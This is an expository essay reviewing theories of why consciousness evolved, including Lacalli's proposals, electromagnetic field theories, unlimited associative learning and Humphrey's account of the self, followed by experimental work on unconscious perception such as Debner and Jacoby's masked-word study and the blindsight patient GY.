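The first grade makes sense only on certain theories of what feelings are. Neurons work by moving charged particles across their membranes, which produces an electromagnetic field that researchers can record from the scalp with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Lindahl (2016) points out in *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields* that some theorists identify consciousness with part of this field, while others think the field is only its physical basis.

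Susan Pockett proposed in *The Nature of Consciousness* that consciousness is identical with certain patterns in the electromagnetic field. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* (Jones and Hunt, 2023) describes some of the evidence, which comes from EEG studies of mammals. Different smells, such as banana and sawdust, were accompanied by different patterns across the brain areas that process smell. The patterns changed when the animals learned to associate a smell with a reward, so they depended on more than the chemicals in the nose. But the neurons that generate the field presumably changed their activity too, so the studies don't show that the experience of a smell is the field rather than the neurons' firing.

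Lacalli calls a field theory "strong" if it identifies a sensation with a pattern in the field. On a "weak" theory, the field only stimulates neurons, which then produce the sensation by a further process that nobody has specified. In the earlier example of the lizard with the delayed snap, the sensation causes the delay if it is the field, but may have no effect if it is a further product of the field.

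Like the identity theories that solve Kim's exclusion problem, a strong theory identifies consciousness with something physical, but with a field instead of neural firing. Feelings then have whatever effects the field has, and the field might have none. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* describes consciousness in Pockett's theory as an epiphenomenon, and a writer on the blog Conscious Entities (2012) treats this as a serious objection. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, also identifies consciousness with the brain's field but insists that the field has outputs as well as inputs.

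There is good evidence that fields can affect neurons. McFadden cites work in which changes of less than a thousandth of a volt across a neuron's membrane altered its firing. In other experiments, artificial fields about as strong as the brain's own changed firing in slices of brain tissue and in whole animals. But a single neuron's field fades quickly. McFadden estimates that it reaches about 200 neurons at most, so a wider effect would require many neurons to fire together.

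It is less clear that fields do enough to guide behaviour. Lacalli (2025), in *Scaling up from sentience*, accepts that neurons influence one another through fields, but notes that this influence is generally thought to be too weak or too slow for all but a few specialised purposes. *Sensing Qualia* similarly objects that the brain's fields look more like by-products than causes of conscious thought and action.

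McFadden argues that if fields influence firing, selection will act on that influence. Genes that make neurons more sensitive to fields will spread where the influence helps, and genes that make them less sensitive will spread where it interferes. The brain should therefore evolve some circuits that respond to fields and others that are largely insensitive to them. McFadden takes these to be the conscious and non-conscious parts of the mind, respectively. This plausibly explains why circuits might differ in their sensitivity to fields, but not why a field should feel like anything.

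Velmans' question therefore remains unanswered. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, accepts that some of the brain's electromagnetic patterns are not conscious. If so, an unfelt pattern might have delayed the lizard's snap just as well as a felt one. Lacalli suggests two answers. Perhaps every field above a certain strength is conscious, so no unfelt field was available for selection to act on. Or perhaps the neurons that receive the signal respond better when it is felt. There is no evidence for either, and even if the first were true, ordinary connections between neurons could still delay a snap without anything being felt.

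Lacalli has since become more cautious about the identity, because a signal's effects may not come from awareness of it. In 2026 Lacalli added that if a conscious signal has effects, we can explain how consciousness *could* have evolved, but not why it *would* have.

Fields have no advantage over other physical candidates in explaining why brain events come with experience. The writer on Conscious Entities argues that anyone who identifies experience with something physical might as well choose the neurons and leave the field out. Jones and Hunt find field theories promising in other ways, particularly in explaining why experience seems unified, but concede that these theories do no better than standard neuroscience on this question.

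### Learning without consciousness

Lacalli's claim about speed has a simpler problem, which doesn't depend on what feelings are. In 2024 Lacalli accepted that learning and memory operate both with and without consciousness. If they do, an unconscious animal's behaviour can change through learning, not only through selection. A lizard that felt nothing might still stop snapping at wasps the day after a sting.

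Lacalli replies that evolution sets the limits of unconscious learning in advance. A reflex may include a mechanism that adjusts it, but the mechanism can only make the kinds of adjustment that selection built into it. For example, each sting might weaken the lizard's snap at striped insects without ever leading the lizard to avoid the bush where the wasps nest. On Lacalli's account, consciousness allows an individual to go beyond such limits.

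Some unconscious learning may well be this narrow, but Lacalli gives no evidence that all of it is. Inherited limits on learning can be wide. An animal able to unconsciously associate any smell with any kind of harm could deal with dangers none of its ancestors had met.

Conscious learning also has inherited limits. Lacalli describes an animal as using memory to choose "from among the available alternatives that evolution has supplied". Experiments could test whether consciousness widens these limits, for example by comparing what people can learn with and without awareness.

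Memory may also explain much of what Lacalli attributes to consciousness. The nestling needs many bouts of thrashing because it keeps no record of them, while the bird can avoid a dangerous tree after a single sighting because it remembers the event. An unconscious brain might be able to store and use such a memory.

By Lacalli's own account, early vertebrates had counterparts of the brain's memory centres, but consciousness is usually thought to have appeared later, among early land vertebrates. If this chronology is right, animals may have used memories to change their behaviour for a long time without being conscious. This is only suggestive, because some biologists argue that consciousness originated earlier, and nobody knows how much those ancient memory centres could do.

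Lacalli acknowledges that the second general function holds only "so long as consciousness is assumed to confer agency". Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on what agency means. In 2023 Lacalli defined it as the ability to initiate and control behaviour consciously. By that definition only conscious animals can have agency, but unconscious animals might still be able to change a preset action just as quickly. In 2024 Lacalli defined agency as the ability to alter a preset sequence of actions. That ability clearly speeds up changes in behaviour, but the definition leaves open whether an animal must be conscious to have it. The argument seems to need the first definition to connect agency with consciousness and the second to connect it with speed.

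In Lacalli's view, consciousness is not enough for agency, as the first grade shows. By 2026 Lacalli was also unsure how much of the learning behind agency has to be conscious. To learn from a sting, a lizard's brain must register that the outcome was bad, but Lacalli cannot rule out that an unfelt signal could do this as well as pain. If so, an animal might learn to control its actions without feeling that anything was good or bad, even if it was conscious in other ways.

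Lacalli has suggested measuring a species' free will by how much its members' behaviour varies because of their experiences rather than their genes and bodies. This might be a good measure of how much individuals learn, but a species that learned unconsciously could score just as highly.

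## Proposals for what consciousness in particular does

If a lizard could learn to leave wasps alone without feeling anything, the speed of learning does not explain why animals became conscious. Any answer to Velmans' question has to identify a particular function of consciousness.

Biologists and philosophers have proposed many functions for consciousness. We can fairly easily show that conscious animals do a certain thing, such as remember where a predator lives, but it is much harder to show that they do it better because they feel something. A useful test for any proposal is whether its explanation would work just as well without the word "conscious".

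### Fear on the way to food

Lacalli's own candidate for the first job is holding animals back from danger. Suppose an early mammal walking towards food notices a smell that it last encountered when it met a predator. The smell revives the memory, which brings back the fear, and the fear slows the animal down or turns it aside. In the 2024 paper on functions, Lacalli leaves open whether the animal set out consciously, and the proposal requires only the restraint to be conscious.

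Recalling a memory takes time, so the animal has usually started moving before it feels the fear. Fear can therefore act as a brake only on fairly slow actions, such as crossing a clearing.

The fear could also become attached to a place. The hippocampus contains "place cells", each active when the animal is in a particular spot. If the animal smells the predator beside a certain tree, its brain may link the place cells for that tree with whatever produces the fear. The animal will then feel afraid whenever it returns, even if the smell has gone. After many encounters like this, it has a map of its home range in which some places feel safer than others, and it can choose its route accordingly. Lacalli uses smell as an example because it is one of the oldest senses and has strong connections to the hippocampus.

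Animals may well work like this, but the explanation doesn't require consciousness. A brain could mark the tree as dangerous and slow the legs without the animal feeling afraid. Lacalli accepts this and says it takes "something of a leap of faith" to suppose that consciousness has an advantage here. Lacalli makes only the weaker claim that combining consciousness with memory is one way of controlling motivation and works well for some tasks.

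Lacalli suggests that a feeling could act as a label that makes a memory easier to find, or that a memory could change an animal's motivation more strongly once it becomes conscious. Lacalli has no argument for preferring either, but cites research on emotional memory as evidence that consciousness plays some part in both storing and recalling memories. To show this, researchers would have to separate the effects of the feeling from those of everything else that happens during an emotion, such as the release of stress hormones.

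### Running the whole brain

A brake on risky actions would be a small part of what a brain does, but human consciousness seems to be involved in much more. Lacalli therefore thinks Velmans' question may have two answers, one for why consciousness first evolved and another for why its role later grew. Lacalli draws the second answer from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed.

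According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, mostly without sharing information. Information becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace" that broadcasts it widely. The smell of the predator would then reach the systems for memory, planning and movement, as well as those that normally process smells. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* reports that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks this allows a brain to keep information for as long as needed, compress it and pass it to higher levels of processing.

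These abilities are useful, but they are benefits of broadcasting. The theory is mainly about what Block calls access consciousness. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) is fairly sure that the theory is right, but notes that it does not cover how anything feels. He adds that engineers have already built versions of a workspace into artificial intelligence.

Lacalli tries to fill this gap by explaining why the top level of control should be conscious when lower levels are not. The explanation starts with the resources that wiring uses. Mengistu and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, evolved simulated neural networks. Some runs selected networks only for solving their tasks, while others also penalised them for each connection. Hierarchies evolved only with the penalty, even when the task itself had a hierarchical structure. The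 hierarchical networks also performed better and adapted faster to new tasks.

Physical connections between neurons take energy to build and maintain, so brains may have become hierarchical because a hierarchy needs fewer of them. Lacalli suggests that consciousness saves still more wiring. A brain that could broadcast conscious signals, as a radio station does, might not need a connection to every circuit that uses them. The saving would be greatest at the top of the hierarchy, where signals must reach the most places. Too many broadcasts lower down would interfere with one another.

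The simulation was not about consciousness. Lacalli extended its result from hierarchies that need less wiring to conscious broadcasts. Nobody knows what resources a conscious signal requires or how far it reaches. Lacalli also sees a deeper problem. If the brain broadcasts through its electromagnetic field, and unfelt fields work in the same way as felt ones, both save the same amount of wiring, so the saving doesn't explain why any field is felt.

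A brain might even work less well if its circuits were conscious. Many theorists think consciousness depends on large groups of neurons firing in synchrony. Neurons that specialise in a fast calculation might do it more slowly if they also had to synchronise with the others, so any benefit of consciousness would have to outweigh the delay.

### Meaning in the genes

Lacalli also thinks that consciousness may give meaning to what an animal senses. If an animal sees a large striped shape with sharp teeth, it feels afraid, and the fear gives the shape its meaning, as something to avoid. Part of this meaning may come from the animal's memories. The rest comes from its genes, which contain the instructions for building the selector circuits behind its fear.

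Natural selection shaped those instructions over many generations, so an animal that feels afraid is having an experience much like one its ancestors had in similar danger. Lacalli calls this inheritance "species memory". On this view, part of the genome of a conscious species records what dangers and rewards are like, and Lacalli thinks no other part does anything similar. If more information is better than less, species memory would answer Velmans' question.

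But genes that build an unfelt reflex, such as freezing under a large shadow, also carry information about what killed earlier generations. Conscious animals inherit a feeling as well, but Lacalli does not show that the feeling gives them more information about the striped shape than an unfelt signal would, or helps them respond better. Defining meaning as something an animal must feel would make it require consciousness, but we would still need to know what having such meaning does for the animal.

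Lacalli writes "I cannot prove this" about the case for meaning, and accepts that there may be non-conscious ways to achieve the same result. Lacalli considers the proposal a serious contender and leaves Velmans' question unresolved.

### Looking and seeing

In the June 2026 proposal about vision, Lacalli gives up the idea of a brain-wide broadcast, at least for the sake of argument. Lacalli supposes that small groups of neurons, or "modules", each produce a sensation of light that affects only what is nearby. A module's position in the brain also affects where its light appears in the animal's experience, which Lacalli calls "position-dependence".

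Without position-dependence, an animal with one eye in sunlight and the other in shade would experience a single medium brightness. With it, and one module for each eye, the animal would experience light on one side and darkness on the other. A few more modules would show it roughly where the light was coming from, and a large number could show it a face. Eyes turn up and down as well as from side to side, so a display that guided them would have two dimensions.

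Following the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, Lacalli thinks the main use of conscious vision is to control gaze. Non-conscious circuits turn the eyes towards things, but may turn them away too soon. A conscious animal might keep watching a dark gap under a log because it remembers what came out last time. Lacalli calls this "looking", as opposed to "seeing", and thinks each animal has to learn to do it. The animal then remembers what it sees while looking, and these memories guide where it looks next.

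Conscious vision could have evolved in two ways. Existing visual circuits could have become conscious, which Lacalli calls conversion, much as bone replaced cartilage in the vertebrate skeleton and largely kept its pattern. Or new structures could have taken over some of the old circuits' work (reallocation), as the first internal skeletons took over from the fluid-filled cavities that had supported the bodies of earlier animals.

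Conversion makes Velmans' question especially hard, because the circuits already worked and it is unclear what they gained by becoming conscious. Under reallocation, conscious vision works differently from the older kind, so it could easily be better at some tasks and worse at others. It might be too slow for a school of anchovies under attack, which have to turn together faster than a shark can adjust its course, but still be useful to an animal with time to look around.

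A different mechanism need not be conscious, however. Lacalli answers that an unconscious brain would have to compute a map of the scene and then find a way to use it, whereas awareness supplies the spatial information directly through the positions of the modules. If this is right, no unconscious mechanism could provide the same display.

This proposal comes closer than Lacalli's others to passing the test. But Lacalli also describes how early fish had a map of the visual scene in the midbrain, which other circuits used to follow moving things. A neuron's position in that map presumably mattered whether or not the fish experienced anything, so it is hard to see why position should need awareness to have its effect.

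Lacalli calls the absence of an unconscious alternative a conjecture, though one with strong logical support. He describes the idea that awareness has such "properties" as a placeholder for something not yet understood. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not explain what advantage conscious vision had. Vision also cannot be the only route to conscious control of action, since people born blind have that control. Lacalli suggests that touch may have mattered more for early mammals that lived in burrows.

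The proposal also does little to explain feelings that have no position, such as fear. Lacalli suggests they may be conscious because they descend from ancestral experiences that did have a position. This explanation is very different from the earlier idea that fear became conscious because it held animals back.

### Learning almost anything

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect consciousness with a very flexible kind of learning they call unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can form a practically endless number of associations between what it perceives, what it does and the results of its actions.

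Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, describe four abilities that make up this kind of learning. Suppose an animal finds an unfamiliar fruit. It can learn to recognise the fruit by its combination of colour, shape and smell, even if other fruits share some of these. It can learn that the fruit is good in one situation and bad in another. It can connect the fruit with a reward or punishment that comes after the fruit is out of sight. It can also build on what it has learned, so that a sound that regularly comes before the fruit becomes attractive too.

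The argument linking this learning to consciousness follows an approach from research on the origin of life. The chemist Tibor Gánti listed eight features that most scientists expect of a minimal living thing, such as metabolism, growth and a boundary. He then looked for one ability that would guarantee all the others, and chose the capacity to pass on an open-ended range of variations. Jablonka and Ginsburg similarly list eight features that most researchers associate with minimal consciousness, including unified perception, selective attention, flexible values and a distinction between self and other. They argue that an animal with unlimited associative learning must have them all. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) therefore treats the learning as a "transition marker", a sign that a lineage has passed from non-conscious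 to conscious life.

Jablonka and Ginsburg treat unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness. They say that anyone who accepts this marker should count the advantages of such learning among the functions of consciousness. These advantages include predicting rewards, keeping a plan in mind and making educated guesses in new conditions. But they are functions of consciousness only if consciousness contributes to the learning and does not merely accompany it.

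Jablonka and Ginsburg see an even closer connection. They think the processes behind the eight features constitute minimal experience. If so, consciousness has whatever effects those processes have, as in the identity theory. It remains unclear why the processes should feel like anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge "some gap" between their description and experience itself, but think biology cannot get much closer.

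They also propose a more general function, giving animals new goals. A conscious animal acts to satisfy needs that it feels, and it can be useful for those feelings to differ from the state of its body. A thirsty antelope feels relief many minutes before the water it drinks has restored its salt balance, so it can leave a waterhole full of predators sooner. A badly injured animal may feel no pain while fear is driving its escape. These examples show how a signal can help by changing before or after the body does, but the signal need not be a feeling. A circuit that detected swallowed water could make the antelope stop drinking without any sense of relief.

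According to the same paper, once animals had conscious goals, their choices began to shape other species. Jablonka and Ginsburg call this "mental selection". Stick insects closely resemble twigs, and some even rock gently in a breeze, because predators ate the less convincing ones. The male Australian peacock spider raises brightly patterned flaps, waves its legs and vibrates, and an unimpressed female may eat him. Jablonka and Ginsburg think such patterns could not have evolved without conscious perception and desire.

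The patterns show that other animals could make fine distinctions. But an unfeeling predator with equally good eyes and brain would have eaten the same insects. Mental selection is therefore evidence for a function of consciousness only if such perception is always conscious, and the theory of unlimited associative learning is supposed to establish that it is. People can learn a surprising amount from things they do not consciously perceive, as noted in a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*. This is why Ginsburg and Jablonka rely on only the most flexible learning.

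### After the hand leaves the stove

The philosophers Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor think that consciousness has at least three functions, and that leading theories leave out the oldest one. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, they assign each function to a different form of consciousness.

"Basic arousal" is sensitivity to pain, pleasure and similar feelings, and it does not require focused attention. It raises an alarm when the body is in danger, such as when it is burning or short of air. "General alertness" is ordinary waking consciousness, which lets someone attend to one thing among several and so helps them learn how a situation works. "Reflexive self-consciousness" is awareness of one's own mental states. For example, someone who knows that they want to go away next weekend can resist the desire or plan around it. Newen and Montemayor count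 this last form as general alertness turned on oneself, so they propose three functions but only two kinds of experience.

They separate basic arousal from the rest partly because it doesn't seem to need the brain's cortex. Children born without a cortex appear to feel comfort and distress. Redinbaugh and colleagues woke anaesthetised macaques by electrically stimulating the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The monkeys reacted to painful stimuli but could not do tasks that required focused attention, and they went under again when the stimulation stopped. Researchers can only infer from such reactions that the children and monkeys feel anything.

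Newen and Montemayor accept that an unconscious mechanism could pull someone's hand off a hot stove, but argue that the pain has other benefits. Because it continues, the person keeps the hand away from the stove and avoids leaning on the hand or gripping things with it while it heals. Pain also responds to many kinds of harm, including unfamiliar ones, and a single burn can teach someone to be careful. They say unconscious learning forms a narrower range of associations and typically takes more than one experience.

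This goes further than most proposals because it specifies tasks that unconscious mechanisms should do badly, which experiments can test. Continuing pain is the weaker part of the case, since an unfelt signal that lasted as long as the injury could also keep weight off the hand. Learning from a single burn is a better candidate, but even if people learn faster when they feel pain, the accompanying brain activity might cause the difference.

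### Hungry, thirsty and afraid

A mammal may be hungry, thirsty and afraid at once but can do only one thing at a time, so it needs some way to decide whether a meal is worth the danger. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed in 1992 that animals use pleasure as the "common currency" for such comparisons. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, give the same role to the value of experiences. Lacalli likens this to accountancy, with feelings serving as a tally that doesn't interfere with the brain's other work.

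Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, describe two later versions of the idea. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch think that feelings matter when an animal has to make trade-offs flexibly. A hermit crab considers many circumstances when deciding whether to fight for a better shell, whereas a nematode worm makes its trade-offs in a fairly fixed way and may not need to feel anything. Moncoucy and colleagues suggest that feelings began as rough signals of what was good for an animal and then became goals in their own right. Animals seek what feels good rather than trying to maximise their number of descendants, and sometimes do so even when it harms their chances of surviving and reproducing.

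A brain probably does need to compare unlike things, and a common scale would help, but the scale requires only amounts, which need not be felt. A shop's till can add up the prices of bread and soap without feeling anything, and even bacteria make simple trade-offs. Brown and Birch's point about flexibility rules out some simple cases, but an unfelt scale could in principle be flexible too.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's possible answer is that experiences are valuable in themselves, and that an animal acts because it cares how things feel. As in Mørch's account, pain would drive the animal away by hurting, so a mere number could not replace it in quite the same way. This would give feelings a function, but it assumes that the hurt itself moves the animal, which epiphenomenalists deny. It also leaves open why evolution produced animals that care about damage, when it might have produced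 animals that simply avoid it.

### A self that matters

Humphrey also thinks that feelings make things matter, but he thinks their main effect is to create a self. The idea goes back to his work as a student in Cambridge with a monkey named Helen. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had removed her primary visual cortex, and she seemed completely blind. Humphrey played with her and offered her treats, and within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. But when she was upset or frightened, she stumbled about as if in the dark.

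Weiskrantz then found blindsight in a man known as DB, who had lost half his field of vision after brain surgery. DB could often guess an object's position and shape, but did not feel that the successful guesses had anything to do with him. Humphrey concludes that sensations make people's perceptions their own. Someone with no sensations, he thinks, would have no self. An animal with a self has a new reason to look after its life, and it can imagine itself in another animal's place to work out what the other feels.

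Humphrey also proposes how sensations evolved. Simple animals first wriggled in different ways in response to light or salt on their skin. Their descendants kept a copy of the commands for these reactions in their brains, as a record of what was happening to them. Later the commands stopped producing movements and went instead to the brain's own map of the body. This created a loop in which activity could keep circulating, and small changes to the loop could produce complicated, stable patterns. Humphrey thinks animals experience these patterns as the rich qualities of sensation.

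Warm blood would have helped, because nerves conduct signals about 5 per cent faster for each extra degree Celsius, and so nearly three times as fast at 37 degrees as at 15. Humphrey suspects that only mammals and birds have feelings, and that these began around 200 million years ago. On his view, frogs and octopuses have a global workspace but feel nothing. Jablonka and Ginsburg date the first consciousness to the Cambrian, roughly 300 million years earlier.

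One of Humphrey's own cases makes the link between sensation and ownership less convincing. Two strokes destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of the brain in a patient known as TN, who reported no visual sensations. Yet TN could walk through a room full of obstacles, and he commented on what he perceived without being asked. Humphrey suggests that DB's remaining normal vision may have kept him from noticing what he could still perceive on his blind side. If so, DB may have disowned his guesses for that reason and not because he lacked sensations. Humphrey could still be right that someone with no sensations of any kind would have no self, but DB and TN cannot show this, because both still had their other senses.

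Even if a felt self depends on sensations, an animal might manage with an unfelt self. Its brain could keep track of its body, prioritize protecting it and use the same information to predict what other animals will do.

### Would the state have done the work anyway?

The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks people often credit consciousness with effects that mental states would have without it. Rosenthal (2008), *Consciousness and its function*, makes this case for thoughts, desires and intentions. A thought about a favourite food can make someone want it, and a thought about where to buy it can send them to the shop. These effects depend on what the thoughts are about, and thoughts can be about things without being conscious. Rosenthal therefore argues that unconscious thoughts can also lead to sensible actions.

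David Armstrong argued that people need to be aware of their own thoughts to decide what to think next, and Edmund Rolls argued that they need this awareness to find mistakes in a long chain of reasoning. Rosenthal replies that a mistaken step will probably conflict with something else the person believes, and the conflict can lead to a correction without anyone monitoring the steps. People do sums better when they think consciously. Rosenthal's explanation is that they learned the rules of arithmetic in words, so putting the steps into words helps them calculate more efficiently and also makes their thoughts conscious.

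Rosenthal also cites experiments by Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006), in which people made complicated consumer choices better when they had not thought about them consciously. A large replication attempt by Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) did not find this advantage, but the argument about content does not depend on it.

On Rosenthal's theory, a thought is conscious when the person also thinks, without consciously working it out, that they are having that thought. He suggests that people with language first developed the ideas of thoughts and desires to explain what they and others said and did. They then became so practised at applying these ideas to themselves that they did so automatically, and their thoughts became conscious. On this account, consciousness was a by-product of a useful way of explaining behaviour. Rosenthal allows that a thought's being conscious may have effects,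 so he is not an epiphenomenalist, but he thinks these effects are too small and too varied to have been much help.

Even if unconscious thinking can be rational, conscious thinking might still be better for some purposes, so Rosenthal's general argument needs to be supplemented by comparisons of the two. The argument also doesn't directly apply to pain, fear or vision, the subjects of most of the other proposals. A thought about a shop can plausibly be the same thought whether or not it is conscious. Polák and Marvan say the same of a pain, but that claim is much more controversial. Still, Rosenthal's question is worth asking about the animal on its way to food. If its brain already represents the danger and can stop its legs, a defender of conscious fear needs to explain what the feeling adds.

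### What can we ask of a biologist?

Jablonka and Ginsburg, Newen and Montemayor, Humphrey and Mikhalevich all wrote for the Royal Society's November 2025 theme issue on the evolutionary functions of consciousness. Other contributors proposed further functions. Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller think that feelings evolved to hold groups together, because being separated felt bad and being with others felt good. Antonella Tramacere suggests that when time seems to slow down in an accident, the mind gains time to work out what to do. Jonathan Crystal thinks that reliving past events lets animals use information that did not seem important at the time.

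In *Pondering “consciousness”*, written jointly with ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad complains that almost none of this explains why anything feels like something. He accepts that feelings help animals learn and decide, but objects that the contributors describe what animals do and then assume that doing it involves feeling. Andrews and Miller do not say why a signal that brings a lost animal back to its group has to feel bad, and Humphrey does not say why things could not matter to an animal in a purely functional way. According to Harnad, the contributors confuse finding out which animals feel with explaining how and why they do.

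In their introduction, the issue's editors, Fitch and colleagues, had already argued instead that testable proposals should come first and that too much attention to qualia has distracted researchers from them. They compare consciousness to flight. A theory that covered both bats and helicopters would not tell us much, but biologists have learned a great deal by asking what particular feathers do. Similarly, if researchers can say exactly what some part of consciousness is for, they can test which animals perform that function and which brain circuits they use for it. The editors also point out that life seemed to require a special spark until scientists explained the processes that make it up.

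They concede that asking what experience is for may beg the question against people who believe zombies are possible, but they think accepting that possibility is "throwing in the towel too soon".

This is sensible advice about research. Darwin could explain a good deal about evolution without knowing how heredity worked, and biologists can study what pain does before anyone explains why it hurts. Harnad's demand for a complete explanation of feeling would delay most of this work. But the editors also say that for consciousness to have a function, conscious processes must do better, on average, than unconscious versions of the same processing. Few of the contributors' proposals, as the editors summarise them, make this comparison.

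The editors cite the harm done by schizophrenia and dementia as initial evidence that consciousness has functions. These conditions change the brain as well as experience, so either change could cause the harm.

| Proposed job | Reason to think that feeling helps | What might do the job without feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Braking risky actions (Lacalli) | Feelings may label memories or make them more powerful | A stored danger signal |
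| Overseeing the whole brain (Lacalli, using global workspace theory) | Conscious broadcasts may save wiring | An unfelt broadcast |
| Giving meaning to what an animal senses (Lacalli) | Inherited feelings carry information from past generations | Inherited reflexes |
| Controlling gaze (Lacalli) | Only awareness may provide a position-dependent display | A map like the one in the fish midbrain |
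| Open-ended learning and new goals (Jablonka and Ginsburg) | The processes behind the learning may constitute experience | The same learning, if those processes can occur without experience |
| Raising an alarm and teaching caution (Newen and Montemayor) | Pain lasts, covers new dangers and can teach in one go | A lasting unfelt signal, if it can teach as quickly |
| Comparing needs (Cabanac; Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry) | Experiences may have value in themselves | A scale of unfelt amounts |
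| Creating a self that matters (Humphrey) | Sensations may make perceptions one's own | An unfelt model of oneself |

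## What people can do without awareness

Newen and Montemayor predicted that people learn less, and more slowly, from things they do not consciously experience. Psychologists usually test predictions like this by presenting something, such as a word, so that people see it in one condition but not in the other. If people can do a task only when they see the word, or do it better when they see it, the psychologists attribute the difference to consciousness.

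Participants in these experiments are awake throughout and lack awareness only of a particular stimulus, so the experiments compare conscious and unconscious states rather than conscious and unconscious creatures. It is also far easier to keep people unaware of a written word than of a burn, so most of the evidence concerns vision, although many proposals about the function of consciousness concern pain and fear.

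### Hiding a word

A word that flashes on an empty screen for a twentieth of a second is easy to read. If other words or patterns appear in the same place just before and after it, people often see only those. Psychologists call this masking. In another method, continuous flash suppression, researchers show the word to one eye and rapidly changing coloured shapes to the other. People see the shapes, and the word may stay invisible for several seconds.

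Some methods of hiding a stimulus interfere with vision more than others. Dehaene (2009), in *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, points out that masking preserves much of the normal activity in the brain areas that recognise objects. Binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture, is related to flash suppression and interferes earlier in visual processing. So if people cannot do a task with a hidden word, the method may have weakened the signal before it reached the circuits for that task.

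Psychologists also have to check that nobody saw the word, and the obvious way is to ask. Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow relied on their own reports in 1884, when they judged which of two nearly equal pressures on a fingertip was heavier. They did better than chance even when they thought they were purely guessing. But people who say they saw or felt nothing may mean only that they weren't sure. After the psychologist Charles Eriksen made this objection in 1960, many researchers turned to an objective test, in which people had to choose between possible answers and counted as unaware only if they did no better than chance.

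The objective test can err in the other direction. If unconscious perception helps people guess, the test will count some of it as conscious. Results can also depend on how strictly researchers apply it. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known 1983 study in which Anthony Marcel counted people as unaware if they got fewer than 60 per cent of answers right, although chance was 50 per cent. Other psychologists used a stricter standard and could not reproduce the result.

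Measures of awareness based on reports and on forced choices may disagree less than psychologists used to think. In a recent experiment that Jimenez and colleagues discuss, the two gave similar values once the researchers put them on the same scale. But neither can easily show that someone had no awareness at all, because a person with a little awareness may also score close to chance.

### Saying the word you were told to avoid

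In *Unconscious Perception*, Debner and Jacoby (1994) found a way to study unconscious perception without first eliminating conscious perception. They flashed a word such as "scalp" between two masking words, then showed 20 students its first three letters, "sca", and asked for a five-letter word beginning with them. In one part of the experiment, the students had to avoid any word that had just appeared, so someone who saw "scalp" could say "scale" instead. Students who saw no suitable word were to give the first completion that came to mind.

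When "scalp" had not appeared, students gave the target word 34 per cent of the time. When it had appeared for half a second, they gave it only 10 per cent of the time, so they understood the instruction and could follow it. But when it had appeared for a twentieth of a second, they gave it 50 per cent of the time. The brief flash made them more likely to say the word they were trying to avoid, whereas conscious perception should have made them less likely to say it.

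In another part, the students had to use the flashed word if they could. They did so 63 per cent of the time after the brief flash and 96 per cent after the long one. Debner and Jacoby combined the two instructions to estimate how much each kind of perception contributed. Let C be the probability that a student consciously sees the word, and U the probability that the word comes out anyway when the student does not. Then:

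probability of giving the word when told to use it = C + U(1 − C)

probability of giving the word when told to avoid it = U(1 − C)

Subtracting the second from the first gives C. For the brief flash, C is 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13, and U is 0.50 ÷ 0.87, about 0.57. Students gave the target 34 per cent of the time without a flash, so unconscious perception added about 0.23. (Debner and Jacoby made the calculation student by student and obtained 0.10 for C and 0.58 for U. They left out six students with perfect scores after the long flash, because the formula would have required dividing by zero.) A conventional test would have attributed the whole difference between 63 and 34 per cent to conscious perception.

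In later experiments, students also had to add two digits on either side of the word. This lowered the estimate of conscious perception but left the estimate of unconscious perception unchanged, as we would expect if the two work independently.

The results suggest that people may need to be aware of information to decide not to act on it, which would give consciousness a function. That function resembles what Lacalli calls agency, the ability to alter a preset action. However, the calculation assumes that students who consciously saw a word could always avoid using it. A student who glimpsed "scalp" might not have been sure enough to reject the word when it came to mind. Debner and Jacoby also acknowledge that students may sometimes have seen a word and forgotten it by the time the three letters appeared.

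### GY's guesses

The same dispute has arisen over GY, a patient who lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain and has blindsight on his right. He denies seeing stationary things there but often guesses correctly about them. Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, showed him a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the part where it was not.

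As the stripes became clearer, GY did better on his good side but worse on his blind side. With the clearest stripes on his blind side, he chose the pattern's true position 62 per cent of the time when asked for the opposite one, nearly as often as when Persaud and Cowey asked him to report the true position (64 per cent). His brain evidently had information about the position, but he could not use it to give the opposite answer. Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was unconscious.

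The philosopher Ian Phillips rejects this conclusion in *Blindsight is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). He thinks GY has faint, strange visual experiences on his blind side but is very reluctant to count them as seeing. His argument uses signal detection theory, which treats perception as a signal that varies randomly. People say they see something only when the signal exceeds a level called the criterion, which can be high or low. When people have to choose between two possibilities, they can pick the one with the stronger signal, so the criterion doesn't matter.

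Earlier tests had shown that GY's criterion was high. It was about 2 standard deviations above neutral when he had to say whether something was there, and close to neutral when he had to say which of two periods it appeared in. Suppose a spot of light raises the signal by 1.5 standard deviations. Someone with GY's high criterion would report the spot only about 11 per cent of the time, but would choose the right period about 86 per cent of the time. This person would seem to be guessing accurately about things they hadn't seen, although the same signal produced both results.

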